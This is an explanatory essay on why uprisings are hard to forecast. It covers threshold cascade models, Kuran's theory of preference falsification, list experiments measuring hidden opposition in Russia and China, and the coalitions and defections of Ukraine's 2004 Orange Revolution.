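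Macy and Evtushenko found that slightly random behaviour made the outcome easier to predict at the critical point Granovetter had identified. They drew 100 groups of 100 people from a population with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds strictly, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. The standard deviation of the outcomes was 42 percentage points, so the average was a poor predictor of any one group's outcome. When people behaved slightly randomly, every group reached full participation, and the differences between groups had almost disappeared after 25 rounds.

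A gap in people's thresholds permanently stops a cascade if everyone follows their threshold exactly. When people are a little erratic, someone with a threshold above the gap soon joins early, and the cascade continues. People also drop out at random, but once most of the group is taking part, the size of the crowd quickly draws them back in. Erratic behavior helps participation spread most in large groups because they have more people who might join early. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation within ten rounds, while groups of ten remained nearly as unpredictable as before.

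A second reason follows from the formula. When people act at random around their thresholds, the effect is much the same as adding a random amount to each threshold, which widens the effective spread. At m = 0.2, the random part has a standard deviation of about 9. Combined with the original 12.2, this gives an effective spread of about 15, well past the critical value. The randomness has moved this population out of the range where forecasts are likely to fail, but other populations will now fall into that range.

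Macy and Evtushenko found a second unpredictable region. It contains groups with too few instigators, whose cascades would reliably fail if everyone followed a strict threshold. With some randomness, a few people occasionally act out of character at the same time and start a cascade that succeeds. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation and suggest that it may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but they don't test this. If they are right, the exact make-up of a very discontented population matters less than Granovetter thought, but some populations that seem unlikely to mobilize could still do so.

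The stabilising effect also depends on two assumptions that are less plausible for real protests. The simulated people make errors independently, so the errors largely average out, whereas a rumour or a rainstorm would affect everyone at once. A simulated cascade can stay stalled for twenty rounds until someone joins by chance, but police may clear a real square before that happens.

### Whether people join because others do

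All these results assume that a larger protest attracts more people. The usual justification is safety in numbers, since the police can't arrest everybody. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, calls this assumption weak. A government can ignore a small protest but not a very large one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. Slee suggests that people may join large protests because those protests matter more.

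The threshold model can accommodate Slee's explanation, because the arithmetic is the same whatever people's reasons for joining. It fits less well when some people would leave a crowd that became too large. Granovetter mentions cautious rioters who might join at 50% participation and go home at 90% for fear of reprisals. If many people behave like this, participation can rise and fall without settling.

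Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested the assumption in Hong Kong before the annual democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go and how many of their fellow participants they thought were planning to. In fact, 17% planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students this figure, then asked all of them how many participants they now thought would actually go. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The final sample contained 1,234 students.

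Some students had guessed below 17% and others above it, so the figure moved their expectations in opposite directions. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimate of turnout by about 4.5 percentage points more than similar students who weren't told the figure. Those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points more. If people join because others do, the first group should have marched more and the second less. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Cantoni and colleagues report.

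| First guess | Told the true figure? | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Too low | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Too high | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |
| Too high | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |

Students were less likely to march if they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that fewer did. A rise of one percentage point in expected turnout lowered a student's chance of marching by about half a percentage point.

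The whole result depends on 37 marchers. If three more of the 113 students in the last row had marched, the larger difference would have shrunk by about 40%. The smaller difference is significant only at the 10% level. But both differences are in the same direction, and when Cantoni and colleagues used a computer to randomly reassign the students 10,000 times, they obtained similar levels of significance. The students reported their own attendance, but most were willing to tell the researchers that they viewed the Chinese Communist Party unfavourably, so there is no strong reason to think that they lied about a legal march.

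Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations. Students may have thought that a march could draw a good turnout without them. They also believed that a crackdown was more likely at a larger march. Finally, going to a small march may show friends more commitment than going to a large one. The evidence for each explanation is suggestive, and the experiment can't separate them.

The experiment also shows that people's intentions can be a poor predictor of turnout. About 17% of the students planned to march, but 3% did. On average, they expected a total crowd of about 143,000, and 26,000 people came. A forecast based on a good survey from the previous week would have been more than five times too high. Some people may have stayed home because the march's planned leader, a bookseller whom mainland authorities had arrested and later returned, withdrew that morning over threats.

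However, the July march is a regular event that the authorities largely tolerated at the time. Cantoni and colleagues think that people are more likely to follow each other in a one-off uprising that will either topple a ruler or be crushed. Where all protest is illegal, the government will almost certainly crack down whatever the size of the crowd, so each extra protester reduces the danger to the others without making a crackdown more likely. This is plausible, but nobody has run a comparable experiment during an uprising.

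Evidence from Chile supports the usual assumption. In *Collective action in networks*, González (2020) used daily attendance records to study more than 500,000 high-school students during the protests of 2011, when students skipped school to demand educational reform. On 16 June, a national day of protest, 21% of students in schools that stayed open were absent, compared with an average of 7% the year before. González reconstructed each student's network from their classmates over the years. Students at the same school had partly different networks, some of which had had more contact with an early university protest. González estimated the influence of peers by comparing similar students whose networks differed in this contact.

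Students were more likely to skip school when more of their network did, and the effect was much stronger once a majority was absent. An earlier version, *Collective Action in Networks* (González 2018), found that students skipped only when more than 40% of their network did. Both results resemble a threshold. School absence is an imperfect measure of protest, though, because some absent students presumably stayed home.

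Even in Chile, the average effect was too weak to guarantee a cascade. González estimates that when the share of a student's network who skipped rose by 1%, that student's own probability of skipping rose by less than 1%. If the response is that weak at every level of participation, each wave of recruits is smaller than the last and the protest can settle at only one level. A cascade with a tipping point requires a stronger response over some range of participation. That may have happened around the point where a majority of a student's network skipped, since the probability of skipping rose sharply there, but the average effect isn't enough to tell whether the response was strong enough.

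The findings from Hong Kong and Chile are easier to reconcile if people respond differently to friends and to strangers. Cantoni and colleagues changed what students believed about the other participants in general, but did not expect to change beliefs about close friends, whose plans the students probably already knew. González measured the influence of current and former classmates. A person could leave the protesting to strangers but still join when friends are going.

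A second experiment in Hong Kong also suggests that personal ties matter. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) report giving randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. Students who attended because of the incentive were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. González cites this work as evidence that social interactions keep people involved.

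Granovetter's model allowed for friendship. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a bystander with a threshold of 50% counts each friend twice. If 15 of the bystander's 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, the bystander counts 63 rioters out of 120 people, or 52.5%, and joins. In Granovetter's simulations, adding friendships often reduced the cascade of 100 rioters to a single rioter, because the people whose thresholds came next in the chain were now responding to different numbers. A forecaster would therefore need to know who is friends with whom, as well as everyone's threshold.

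### Tipping when the thresholds are known

In a laboratory, researchers can set the rewards for conforming and for deviating, so they know far more about people's thresholds than any forecaster does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used this control to test whether a committed minority can overturn an established habit. In the experiment, as described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 people each earned money by agreeing on a linguistic convention. Once a group had agreed, the researchers' confederates joined it and pushed for a different one.

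Centola and colleagues varied the share of confederates between groups. Beforehand, they had used a theoretical model to predict that the critical share would be about 25%. Smaller minorities failed to overturn the convention, while minorities that reached the critical size consistently succeeded. The prediction was a success for this kind of theory, but 25% is not a general rule for protests. The critical share depends on the setting, and the participants risked only a little money. The confederates also never gave up, whereas real activists may be arrested or become discouraged.

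*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, a 2021 paper by the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, came closer to the problem of forecasting an uprising. The participants' own preferences gradually shifted away from an established norm, without confederates pushing for change. Anyone who broke with the norm paid a penalty for not matching the others. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful to them, even when they could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high.

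So tipping can be highly predictable when researchers know the rewards and penalties that produce the thresholds. It is harder to tell how accurate their predictions would be if they had to estimate the thresholds from ordinary data. Granovetter describes one attempt, a 1977 doctoral thesis by David Dozier on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages between 1964 and 1973. Dozier knew the month each woman first adopted it, and could infer her threshold from how many others had adopted before her. Using 18 of the villages, he estimated how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics. He then predicted the thresholds in the other five villages, and used them to predict how many women would eventually adopt.

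The results depended on how well he could estimate the thresholds. When the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation, the threshold model did worse than ordinary regression. When they explained slightly more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost perfectly accurate. Granovetter cautions that this was not a true forecast, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period began.

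Dozier could learn from villages where women had faced the same choice under similar conditions. For forecasters of uprisings, the nearest equivalent would be a record of who joined an earlier uprising, and in what order. But Granovetter stresses that a person's threshold can change from one riot to the next, because it depends on the dangers and rewards of each situation. Even a complete record of one uprising might therefore be a poor guide to the thresholds in the next.

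## Preferences that people hide

Granovetter's model doesn't explain where people's thresholds come from. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) traces them to a choice people constantly face under a repressive government: whether to say what they think. Many people who dislike such a government pretend to support it. Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misstating what one wants because of perceived social or political pressure. A person's private preference is what they would choose in a secret ballot, and their public preference is what they claim to want.

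If Kuran is right, forecasters face a harder problem than an unlucky spread of thresholds, because the people whose thresholds they need to know have good reasons to hide them.

### What it costs to lie and to speak out

In Kuran's model, everyone publicly sides with either the government or the opposition, and considers both reputation and integrity when choosing. Reputation matters because each camp rewards its supporters and punishes its opponents, and a camp with more people can do both more effectively. Integrity matters because people find it unpleasant to lie about their views, and more so the further the lie is from the truth.

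In this calculation, people ignore how much they want the government to fall, because one person's stance has almost no effect on whether it does. Even someone who longs for a revolution has little to gain from being the first to oppose the government openly.

Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (entirely with the government) to 1 (entirely with the opposition), and let S be the share of people the person expects to oppose the government openly. The person joins the opposition when

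F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F and f are the reputational rewards of siding with the opposition and with the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. The person's threshold is the value of S at which the two sides are equal.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that siding with the government is worth 10 points when everyone supports it, and proportionally less as its support falls. The opposition's rewards work the same way, and complete honesty is worth 6 points. The last column shows what happens if the government halves its rewards and penalties.

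| Private view | Threshold | Threshold after the government eases off |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely with the opposition (x = 1) | 20% | Joins alone |
| Undecided (x = 0.5) | 50% | 33% |
| Entirely with the government (x = 0) | 80% | 73% |

When nobody else is protesting, a committed opponent of the government gets 10 points for lying about their views and 6 for speaking out, so they lie. A country made up entirely of such people would have no protest. If the government then became less repressive, lying would be worth only 5 points, and everyone would speak out at once even though their opinions had not changed.

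In Kuran's 1989 model, a rise in private discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but can't start one by itself. Loosening repression can both prepare the way and start the revolution. A sudden belief that the opposition is larger than it looked can also start one, if conditions are already ripe. This would explain why hardship is a poor guide to unrest. Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. The model also fits Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform.

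New forms of protest can also lower people's thresholds for joining. *Introduction to Activism* gives the example of the blank sheets of paper that Chinese demonstrators held up against the zero-COVID policy. Holding up a blank sheet breaks no law, so it is less risky than shouting a slogan. A pollster who had asked people whether they would join an ordinary demonstration would not have measured their willingness to join this kind.

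### Ten people and one bad day

*Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article, reduces the argument to a society of ten people. Their thresholds, as percentages of the population, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

Person 1 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition starts at 10%. Nobody else is willing to join at that level, so opposition stays there. Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and their threshold for joining falls from 20% to 10%. Person 2 joins, which brings opposition to 20%. That is enough for person 3 to join, which is enough for person 4, and so on up to person 9. Open opposition has risen from 10% to 90%, and only person 10 has not joined.

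The arithmetic comes from Granovetter, and Kuran added that nobody could have seen the change coming. Person 2 professed support for the government until the day they joined the opposition, and would have kept doing so if the encounter had lowered their threshold only to 11. If person 3's threshold had been 30, the same encounter would have raised the opposition to 20% and no further. In either case, an observer would have seen one dissident and nine loyal citizens until person 2 joined.

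The two versions of the theory differ over what can start a revolution. In the 1989 model, resentment alone never can, because even the government's fiercest opponents start out unwilling to act alone. In the later ten-person example, one person's growing resentment is enough. The later version is more realistic, since most countries have a few people who will protest whatever the risk. But it makes forecasting harder, because the decisive change can be in one person's private feelings as well as in public policy.

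Kuran also proposed a measure of how close a society is to revolution, which he called revolutionary potential. It is the increase in open opposition that a revolution would bring, minus the push needed to start it, both as shares of the largest possible increase. In one of his examples, opposition would need to reach 50% to sustain itself and would then rise to 80%, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In another, a push to 20% would bring everyone over, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In a third, no push would work, so the potential is zero. All three societies start with no open opposition, so they look equally stable.

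The model also gives some people more weight than others. A lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential group can carry out a revolution.

### Why everyone misjudges the situation

Preference falsification misleads the government, because it hears mainly praise, and also misleads the opposition and ordinary citizens. People know their own views and perhaps those of relatives and close friends, but they can infer little from these about the country as a whole. A citizen could in principle poll others, but polling is expensive, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

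Kuran's evidence from Russia shows that even revolutionaries and diplomats can fail to foresee a revolution. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, predicted that the revolution would come too late for men of his age. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious". Both supporters and opponents of the Tsar thought the army would protect him. But the regiments that normally guarded the capital were at the front, and many of their replacements were new recruits who sympathized more with the crowds.

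On 23 February, people in Petrograd were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage. An industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women were leaving their factories early to march for Women's Day. The combined crowd brought down the dynasty within four days. Hidden discontent explains why so many people were ready to join and why the soldiers gave way, but not why all these people were in the streets on the same day, which was largely chance.

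Some governments commission honest polls but keep the results secret. According to a source that *Now out of Never* cites, every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a warning to researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig also held survey data from before the revolution in East Germany. Its director distributed tables of the results at a conference in February 1991, more than a year after the Berlin Wall fell. The people who could see such figures worked for the state, and citizens who didn't know that others shared their views had no reason to think that an uprising could succeed.

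After a revolution, the incentives reverse, and people who supported the old government until its last week have reason to say they always hated it. Kuran compares this with elections, after which more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did. Historians then find plenty of testimony that discontent was deep and widespread, which makes the revolution look inevitable.

Historians also look for causes as large as the event. Marxist accounts of 1917 point to the many strikes of the preceding decades. Kuran objects that there were far fewer strikes in the decade before the revolution than in the decade before that. Similarly, writers who trace the Iranian revolution to economic disappointment rarely ask why Turkey, Brazil and India had no revolution, even though the economic shocks of the 1970s also hurt some groups there severely.

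Kuran's theory that people hide their political preferences may also weaken his own evidence. He cites Iranian accounts, written after the revolution, of people who had joined the Shah's political party and privately resented it. Anyone who had served the Shah had a strong motive to say that, as Kuran admits in a footnote. If people falsify their preferences after a revolution as well as before, memoirs are weak evidence of what they thought beforehand, and a good test of the theory needs evidence from before the uprising.

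### What would refute the theory

Kuran (1995) argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutions will keep surprising the world because people will keep hiding their preferences. Forecasters can still identify vulnerable countries, but a model that successfully predicted when and where revolutions occur would disprove his claim.

This claim is weaker than saying that revolutions are unpredictable, and it is consistent with a model that ranks countries well by risk. Kuran held much the same view in 2024. In an interview with Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he says that structural conditions matter because without them there would be no large group of people with something to hide, but that nobody can know which event will set those people off. He says that dozens of people had set themselves on fire before Mohamed Bouazizi did so in Tunisia,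 and none of those earlier acts led to a revolution.

Other scholars have reached similar conclusions by different routes. The French sociologist François Chazel credits the historian Niki Keddie with opening the debate with the example of Iran. Keddie and others argued that events with drastic consequences need not have equally important causes. Chazel sees some merit in this argument because too much remains uncertain about whether a mobilization will emerge.

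Kuran's claim includes no standard for how accurate a model would have to be to refute it. One correct forecast could be luck, so a fair standard would be a long record of probabilities for particular countries and months, scored on how well they predict the onset of revolutions. The claim is also hard to confirm. If revolutions keep surprising people, that gives little support to the idea that hidden preferences are the cause, because continued surprise also fits Granovetter's theory, in which nobody hides anything, and could result from bad data or too few cases to learn from.

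The claim that vulnerable countries can be identified is useful only if the list is short. Kuran's 2011 Project Syndicate article on the Arab uprisings, *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, warns that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression stops people from expressing their political preferences openly, which covers a large part of the world. In the 2024 interview, he was more specific about Turkey, where he thought a charismatic opposition leader could have won by a landslide and that it was "just a matter of time" before this happened. Like many warnings of revolution, this prediction has no deadline, so it is difficult to score.

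### Whether people know what they would do

The sociologist Charles Kurzman raised a deeper objection in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004). He argues that people in a crisis don't know beforehand what they will do, whereas Kuran assumes that they have a settled preference and hide it. Iranians in 1978 were trying to work out what everyone else would do, and they changed their minds as rumours and news came in. Many joined once they thought the movement could succeed. On this view, researchers can't uncover people's intentions in the months before an uprising because those intentions aren't yet fixed.

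Kurzman and Kuran both argue that people are more willing to protest if they expect others to join, but they disagree about whether that willingness exists before a protest starts. If Kurzman is right, forecasting is harder than Kuran thinks, because even people who answered pollsters truthfully could not say how many others would have to protest before they joined.

Kuran's theory can answer part of the objection, because people can know that they dislike a government without knowing whether they would march against it. An Iranian in 1977 could have been certain that he disliked the Shah without knowing what he would do if a million people filled the streets. So private preferences may be stable enough to measure even if people's thresholds for joining a protest are not.

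The Hong Kong march of 2016 supports Kurzman on this point, because most of the students who planned to go stayed away. They were deciding about a legal, annual event one week away, so answers about a hypothetical uprising would presumably be even less reliable. But Kurzman's argument would be stronger if it included a measure of how unstable people's intentions were. Most Iranians' accounts of their confusion in 1978 also date from after the revolution, so hindsight could have distorted them.

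Private preferences may be less stable than Kuran's model assumes. The model treats them as given, so a cascade reveals what people already wanted. In experiments embedded in four surveys in Russia, giving people information about President Vladimir Putin's popularity changed how much they supported him. A test with indirect questions suggested that the change was genuine. If a leader's popularity makes people like him, news that others are deserting him can turn real supporters into opponents. Some people in a revolutionary crowd may therefore have had no hidden opposition when the protests began.

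### Explaining everything after the event

Slee raises another objection, that the theory explains little because it can accommodate any outcome. Before an uprising, a country full of people hiding their hatred of the government looks the same as a country full of contented people, and only an uprising shows which it was. The theory attributes an uprising to falsified preferences, but if none occurs, it allows that people were either content or had thresholds that happened to be badly arranged for a cascade. Slee also thinks writers who use the theory are tempted to attribute their own opinions to a silent majority, and accuses Kuran of doing this in his discussion of affirmative action in the United States.

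The political theorist Xavier Marquez, whom Slee quotes, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether the people of Tripoli "genuinely" supported Muammar Gaddafi before they turned against him. They obeyed him because of a combination of threats, rewards, habits and beliefs, and later they stopped. Marquez sees no reason to treat genuine support, separate from coercion and money, as a further cause of their obedience.

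Two populations may obey equally well, one from fear and the other from loyalty, but they will behave differently if the police stop shooting. A forecaster who separates these causes of obedience can see which government is more likely to fall if one of the causes weakens.

Besides surprise, Kuran's theory predicts that a ruler's most sincere supporters will be the last to desert him, because deserting would require the biggest lie from them. It also predicts that revolutionary governments will distrust their own followers. Many people who marched against the Shah did not want a religious state, and Kuran argues that Iran's new rulers turned on former allies because they had seen how quickly apparent support could vanish. These predictions help test the theory but are not decisive, since revolutionary leaders also purge allies for simpler reasons, such as competition for power.

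The best answer to Slee is to measure concealment before the event, as researchers were able to do in Nicaragua's election of February 1990. Many polls had shown the governing Sandinistas ahead, but they lost. Katherine Bischoping and Howard Schuman's *Pens and Polls in Nicaragua* (1992) describes a small experiment before the vote in which interviewers recorded answers with pens that carried one side's slogan, the other's, or none. The opposition led only among people whose interviewer held an opposition pen. Voters' answers depended on who they thought was asking, and the answers given to interviewers with opposition pens were closer to the result of the secret ballot.

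Slee thinks Kuran's reading of the Nicaraguan polls is too hasty, because a wrong poll doesn't prove a decade of oppression. That is a fair objection, but the experiment does show that some voters were hiding their intentions, without relying on an uprising as evidence. Such a check is rarely possible for revolutions, because the governments most at risk seldom hold honest elections.

### Asking an indirect question

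Researchers usually can't wait for a secret ballot, so they look for ways to let people answer honestly without revealing their own view, most commonly the list experiment. The Russian investigative outlet iStories (2024) describes how researchers used one to check Putin's approval rating, which the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, put at 85–87% that year.

The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Each person in the first group sees a list of, say, three politicians and reports only how many they support. The second group does the same with a list that adds Putin. A person who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two. Because the groups are random, both should support the first three politicians equally often, so any difference between their average answers must come from Putin.

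Suppose that each group has 500 people. The first group supports 1.10 politicians on average and the second 1.90. The estimated support for Putin is

1.90 − 1.10 = 0.80, or 80%

If 87% of people support him when asked directly, the apparent concealment is 7 percentage points.

The protection comes at a high price in precision. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is

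1.96 × √(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points either way. A direct question put to 1,000 people has a margin of about 2 points. The real amount of concealment in this example could be anything from zero to about 18 points. To get the margin of the list experiment down to 2 points, the researchers would need nearly 30,000 respondents. With 1,600 respondents, a common size for a national poll, the margin is about 9 points.

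The method can also suffer from a floor effect, which a larger sample doesn't fix. Someone who supports none of the four politicians must answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support Putin. A frightened person may say "one" instead, which makes Putin look more popular than he is.

Another problem, artificial deflation, makes a leader look less popular. People tend to undercount when a list is longer, even if nothing on it is sensitive. Researchers check for this with a placebo experiment, which adds an item that nobody has a reason to lie about. Suppose that 60% of people agree with that item when asked directly, but the list method gives an estimate of 50%. The longer list has apparently lowered the estimate by 10 points. If the same thing happens with Putin, a 15-point gap between direct and indirect questions would include only about 5 points of real concealment.

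### Putin and the Chinese Communist Party

The first list experiments on Putin found little concealment. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran several in early 2015, about a year after Russia annexed Crimea. They estimated his support at about 80%, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions. They found little sign of floor effects, and placebo experiments suggested that artificial deflation might have made the estimates slightly too low. They concluded that his ratings largely reflected what Russians thought.

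Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, a period that includes the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* reports estimates of his support 10 to 20 points lower than in opinion polls, but the placebo experiments showed that the method was probably understating it. In an article for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, the researchers write that his true support is considerably more uncertain than it appeared in 2015.

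The difference between the two sets of results may mean that Russians had begun to hide their opposition, since repression had increased. But the gap could also have grown because respondents undercounted more in the later surveys. The researchers rightly do not choose between these explanations. Even if the whole gap was hidden opposition, a majority still supported Putin whenever his direct rating was above 70%.

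Studies of China have reported more concealment. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, asked Chinese internet users four common questions about support for the government, both directly and in list experiments. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower in the list experiments. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90% of respondents approved of the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They regard even this range as an upper bound, because some people may not trust the list format to hide their answers.

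Nicholson and Huang (2022) dispute this kind of result in *Making the List*, arguing that artificial deflation also affects list experiments in China, so the method can exaggerate how much people conceal. The objection is serious, given what happened in Russia. Some concealment in China still seems likely, because only a great deal of deflation could explain a gap of 25 points or more. But the amount of concealment is much less certain than the published estimates suggest.

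| Study | Support when asked directly | Support in list experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, early 2015 | Within 10 points of the list estimate | About 80% |
| Putin, late 2020 to mid-2022 | As in opinion polls | 10 to 20 points lower, before allowing for deflation |
| Chinese government, 2019 study | Varies by question | 24.5 to 26.5 points lower |
| Chinese Communist Party, 2024 study | Over 90% | 50% to 70% |

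None of these estimates came with a forecast of unrest, and it is hard to see what forecast they could have supported. The figures for China imply that hundreds of millions of people may not support the party. Under Kuran's theory, a government can survive indefinitely without such broad support, as long as each of its opponents is waiting for the others to act.

### What an exact measurement would leave out

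Even a survey without these errors, which measured private opposition exactly, would have given no warning in Kuran's ten-person society. Suppose everyone except person 10 privately opposed the government. The survey result would be 90% both before and after person 2's visit to the ministry, because person 2 was already an opponent and only became more determined. The outcome depended on how many others had to oppose the government publicly before person 2 would, which the survey doesn't measure.

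A forecaster would therefore need to know how strongly people feel and how much they fear the consequences of speaking out. Carter, Carter and Schick used list experiments to ask about fear indirectly as well, and estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the government. This comes closer to measuring thresholds than a question about approval does. But it doesn't show how many others would have to protest before those citizens overcame their fear, and Kurzman would doubt that they know this themselves.

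People's beliefs about each other also matter and can change overnight. Kuran's revolutionary potential depends on how large the opposition would have to appear before it could sustain itself. Researchers might use a survey to measure how large people currently believe the opposition is, but they couldn't use it to predict the speech, video or crowded square that would change people's minds.

The people with the most influence may also barely affect a national average. In February 1917, the outcome depended heavily on the soldiers in one city. A representative national survey of 1,600 adults would include very few soldiers from any one garrison, and those few would have had particular reason to guard their answers.

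In 1989, Kuran hoped it might soon be possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. He pointed to work at the Allensbach Institute on detecting changes in private preferences and measuring the gap between private and public ones. Repeated list experiments could help. If respondents undercount by the same amount every year, the error cancels out when researchers compare years, and a steady fall in private support would be a useful sign that a country was becoming more vulnerable. But the margin of error is larger for a change than for a single estimate. With 1,600 respondents in each survey, the margin for a change is about 12 points, so a government could lose the private support of a tenth of its population between two surveys without researchers being able to detect it.

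## Coalitions that form after the protest has begun

Even a perfect count of a government's opponents would not show whether they will act together. On the eve of Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, only about 10% of Ukrainians rated President Leonid Kuchma positively, and his rating had been about that low for several years, including 2002. Yet in surveys that Beissinger compares in *Mechanisms of Maidan*, 6% of Ukrainians said they had joined a demonstration in 2002, 22% in 2004 and 7% in 2006.

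Ukraine's 2004 protests, known as the Orange Revolution, followed a rigged vote and forced the authorities to hold a new one. They grew because groups with different aims took to the streets together, and they succeeded partly because officials, soldiers and police stopped obeying orders. Neither had happened when the first protesters arrived, so a forecaster would have had to predict alliances that didn't exist yet.

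### How the Orange Revolution grew

The trigger came on 21 November 2004, when officials falsified the results of the presidential run-off in favour of Kuchma's prime minister, Viktor Yanukovych. Unusually, a forecaster could have known the date in advance. Most Ukrainians expected fraud, and supporters of the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, had been preparing to protest for at least six weeks. They used campaign methods that had worked in Serbia and Georgia. But the same methods failed in Belarus, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Russia, so knowing the trigger and its date was not enough to predict an uprising.

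The first crowd gathered the next day on the Maidan, Kyiv's main square. A forecaster could have counted the activists who were meant to start it, since the youth organisation Pora had about 30,000 of them across the country. The organisers expected 60,000 to 70,000 people at most, because no earlier rally had drawn more. Yushchenko's campaign manager later recalled a higher forecast of at least 100,000, based on the response to earlier invitations and radio announcements. At 11 a.m. about 30,000 people had come, and staff at campaign headquarters called it a catastrophe. The crowd grew to 200,000 that day and almost a million over the following days. The first day's turnout was two to three times what the organisers had forecast, even though they had better data on turnout than any outsider.

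Kuchma's government had used violence against protesters before, and many people expected it to do so again. On 28 November it tried to regain control by force but gave up, largely because of defections in the secret police and the army. People could predict from the government's past behaviour that it would try force, but not whether its forces would obey.

By then many new groups had joined. The first to follow the activists were mainly office workers and students with loose ties to the campaign. Many employers who sympathised with the opposition let their staff protest without losing pay. A forecaster could have listed these groups beforehand, but specialists did not expect them to act. Dominique Arel, a scholar of Ukraine, recalled that participants at every seminar he had attended in the previous few years, including one he hosted a month before the run-off, had agreed that Ukrainian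 civil society was too weak to resist.

Officials changed sides in public. On 23 November, 350 diplomats declared their support for Yushchenko. Television journalists denounced their bosses on air, and cadets from the interior ministry's academy marched into the square wearing orange. On 3 December the Supreme Court invalidated the election. A forecaster could have seen that Kuchma's allies were quarrelling over property and were therefore less likely to stay loyal, but could not have predicted which of them would leave or when.

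Before the protests, the mayor of Kyiv is said to have told a Yushchenko aide, "If you bring out 100,000 I'm with you", and added that he would not be if it was 99,000. But he kept playing both sides after the crowd had passed that threshold, and publicly backed the protest only when it was several times larger. Kurzman's doubt about whether people know what they would do seems to apply to politicians too.

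Soldiers and police have an even stronger reason to wait for each other. Someone who disobeys an order alone can expect punishment, but commanders can do little if a whole unit refuses. Each visible defection also makes protesting look safer, which draws more protesters, and the larger crowd makes another defection more likely. If so, defections will tend to come in clusters and with little warning. Testing this would require knowing what soldiers expect each other to do, which armies have good reason to hide from forecasters.

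### Protesters who shared an opponent

Two surveys recorded who took part in the Orange Revolution. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology interviewed 2,044 adults in mid-December 2004, before the repeat election. Ukraine's Academy of Sciences interviewed 1,801 in March 2005, after Yushchenko had won. Beissinger used both in *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution* (2013) to find out what the protesters had in common.

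The protesters had very little in common on policy. Beissinger sorted 247 protesters from the March survey by their answers to nine questions and found three groups, each about a third of the total.

| Group | Privatisation and land sales | Foreign policy | Multiparty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-market nationalists | In favour | Towards the West | In favour |
| Anti-market nationalists | Against | Towards the West | Sharply divided |
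| Socialists | Against | Towards Russia | Not in favour |

However, all three groups gave Kuchma an average rating of 1.7 or 1.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. Political scientists call this a negative coalition, meaning people who disagree on most major issues but reject the same ruler. Only 34% of the protesters thought that Ukraine needed a multiparty system, and 38% thought it did not, although many observers had described the protests as a revolution for democracy.

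The March survey could exaggerate this variety because it probably counted some people who had stayed at home as protesters. Among respondents who said they had voted, 62% claimed to have chosen Yushchenko, although he officially won 52%. Beissinger estimates that up to 10–12% of the sample misreported what they had done. But the December survey, taken before anyone knew who would win, also suggests mixed motives. When asked for the two main reasons why people had protested, two-thirds of protesters chose electoral fraud and only 40% chose the defence of a just, democratic society.

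Kuchma's unpopularity also left the government with few defenders. The repeat election was fairly close, at 52% to 44%, but among protesters the opposition outnumbered the government's side by almost four to one in the December survey and almost nine to one in the March survey. Even people who opposed the revolution rated Kuchma poorly on average. Many of them disliked Yushchenko but did not want to stand in the cold for Kuchma. Pollsters could have measured this beforehand by asking people whether they would turn out to defend the government as well as whether they would vote for its candidate.

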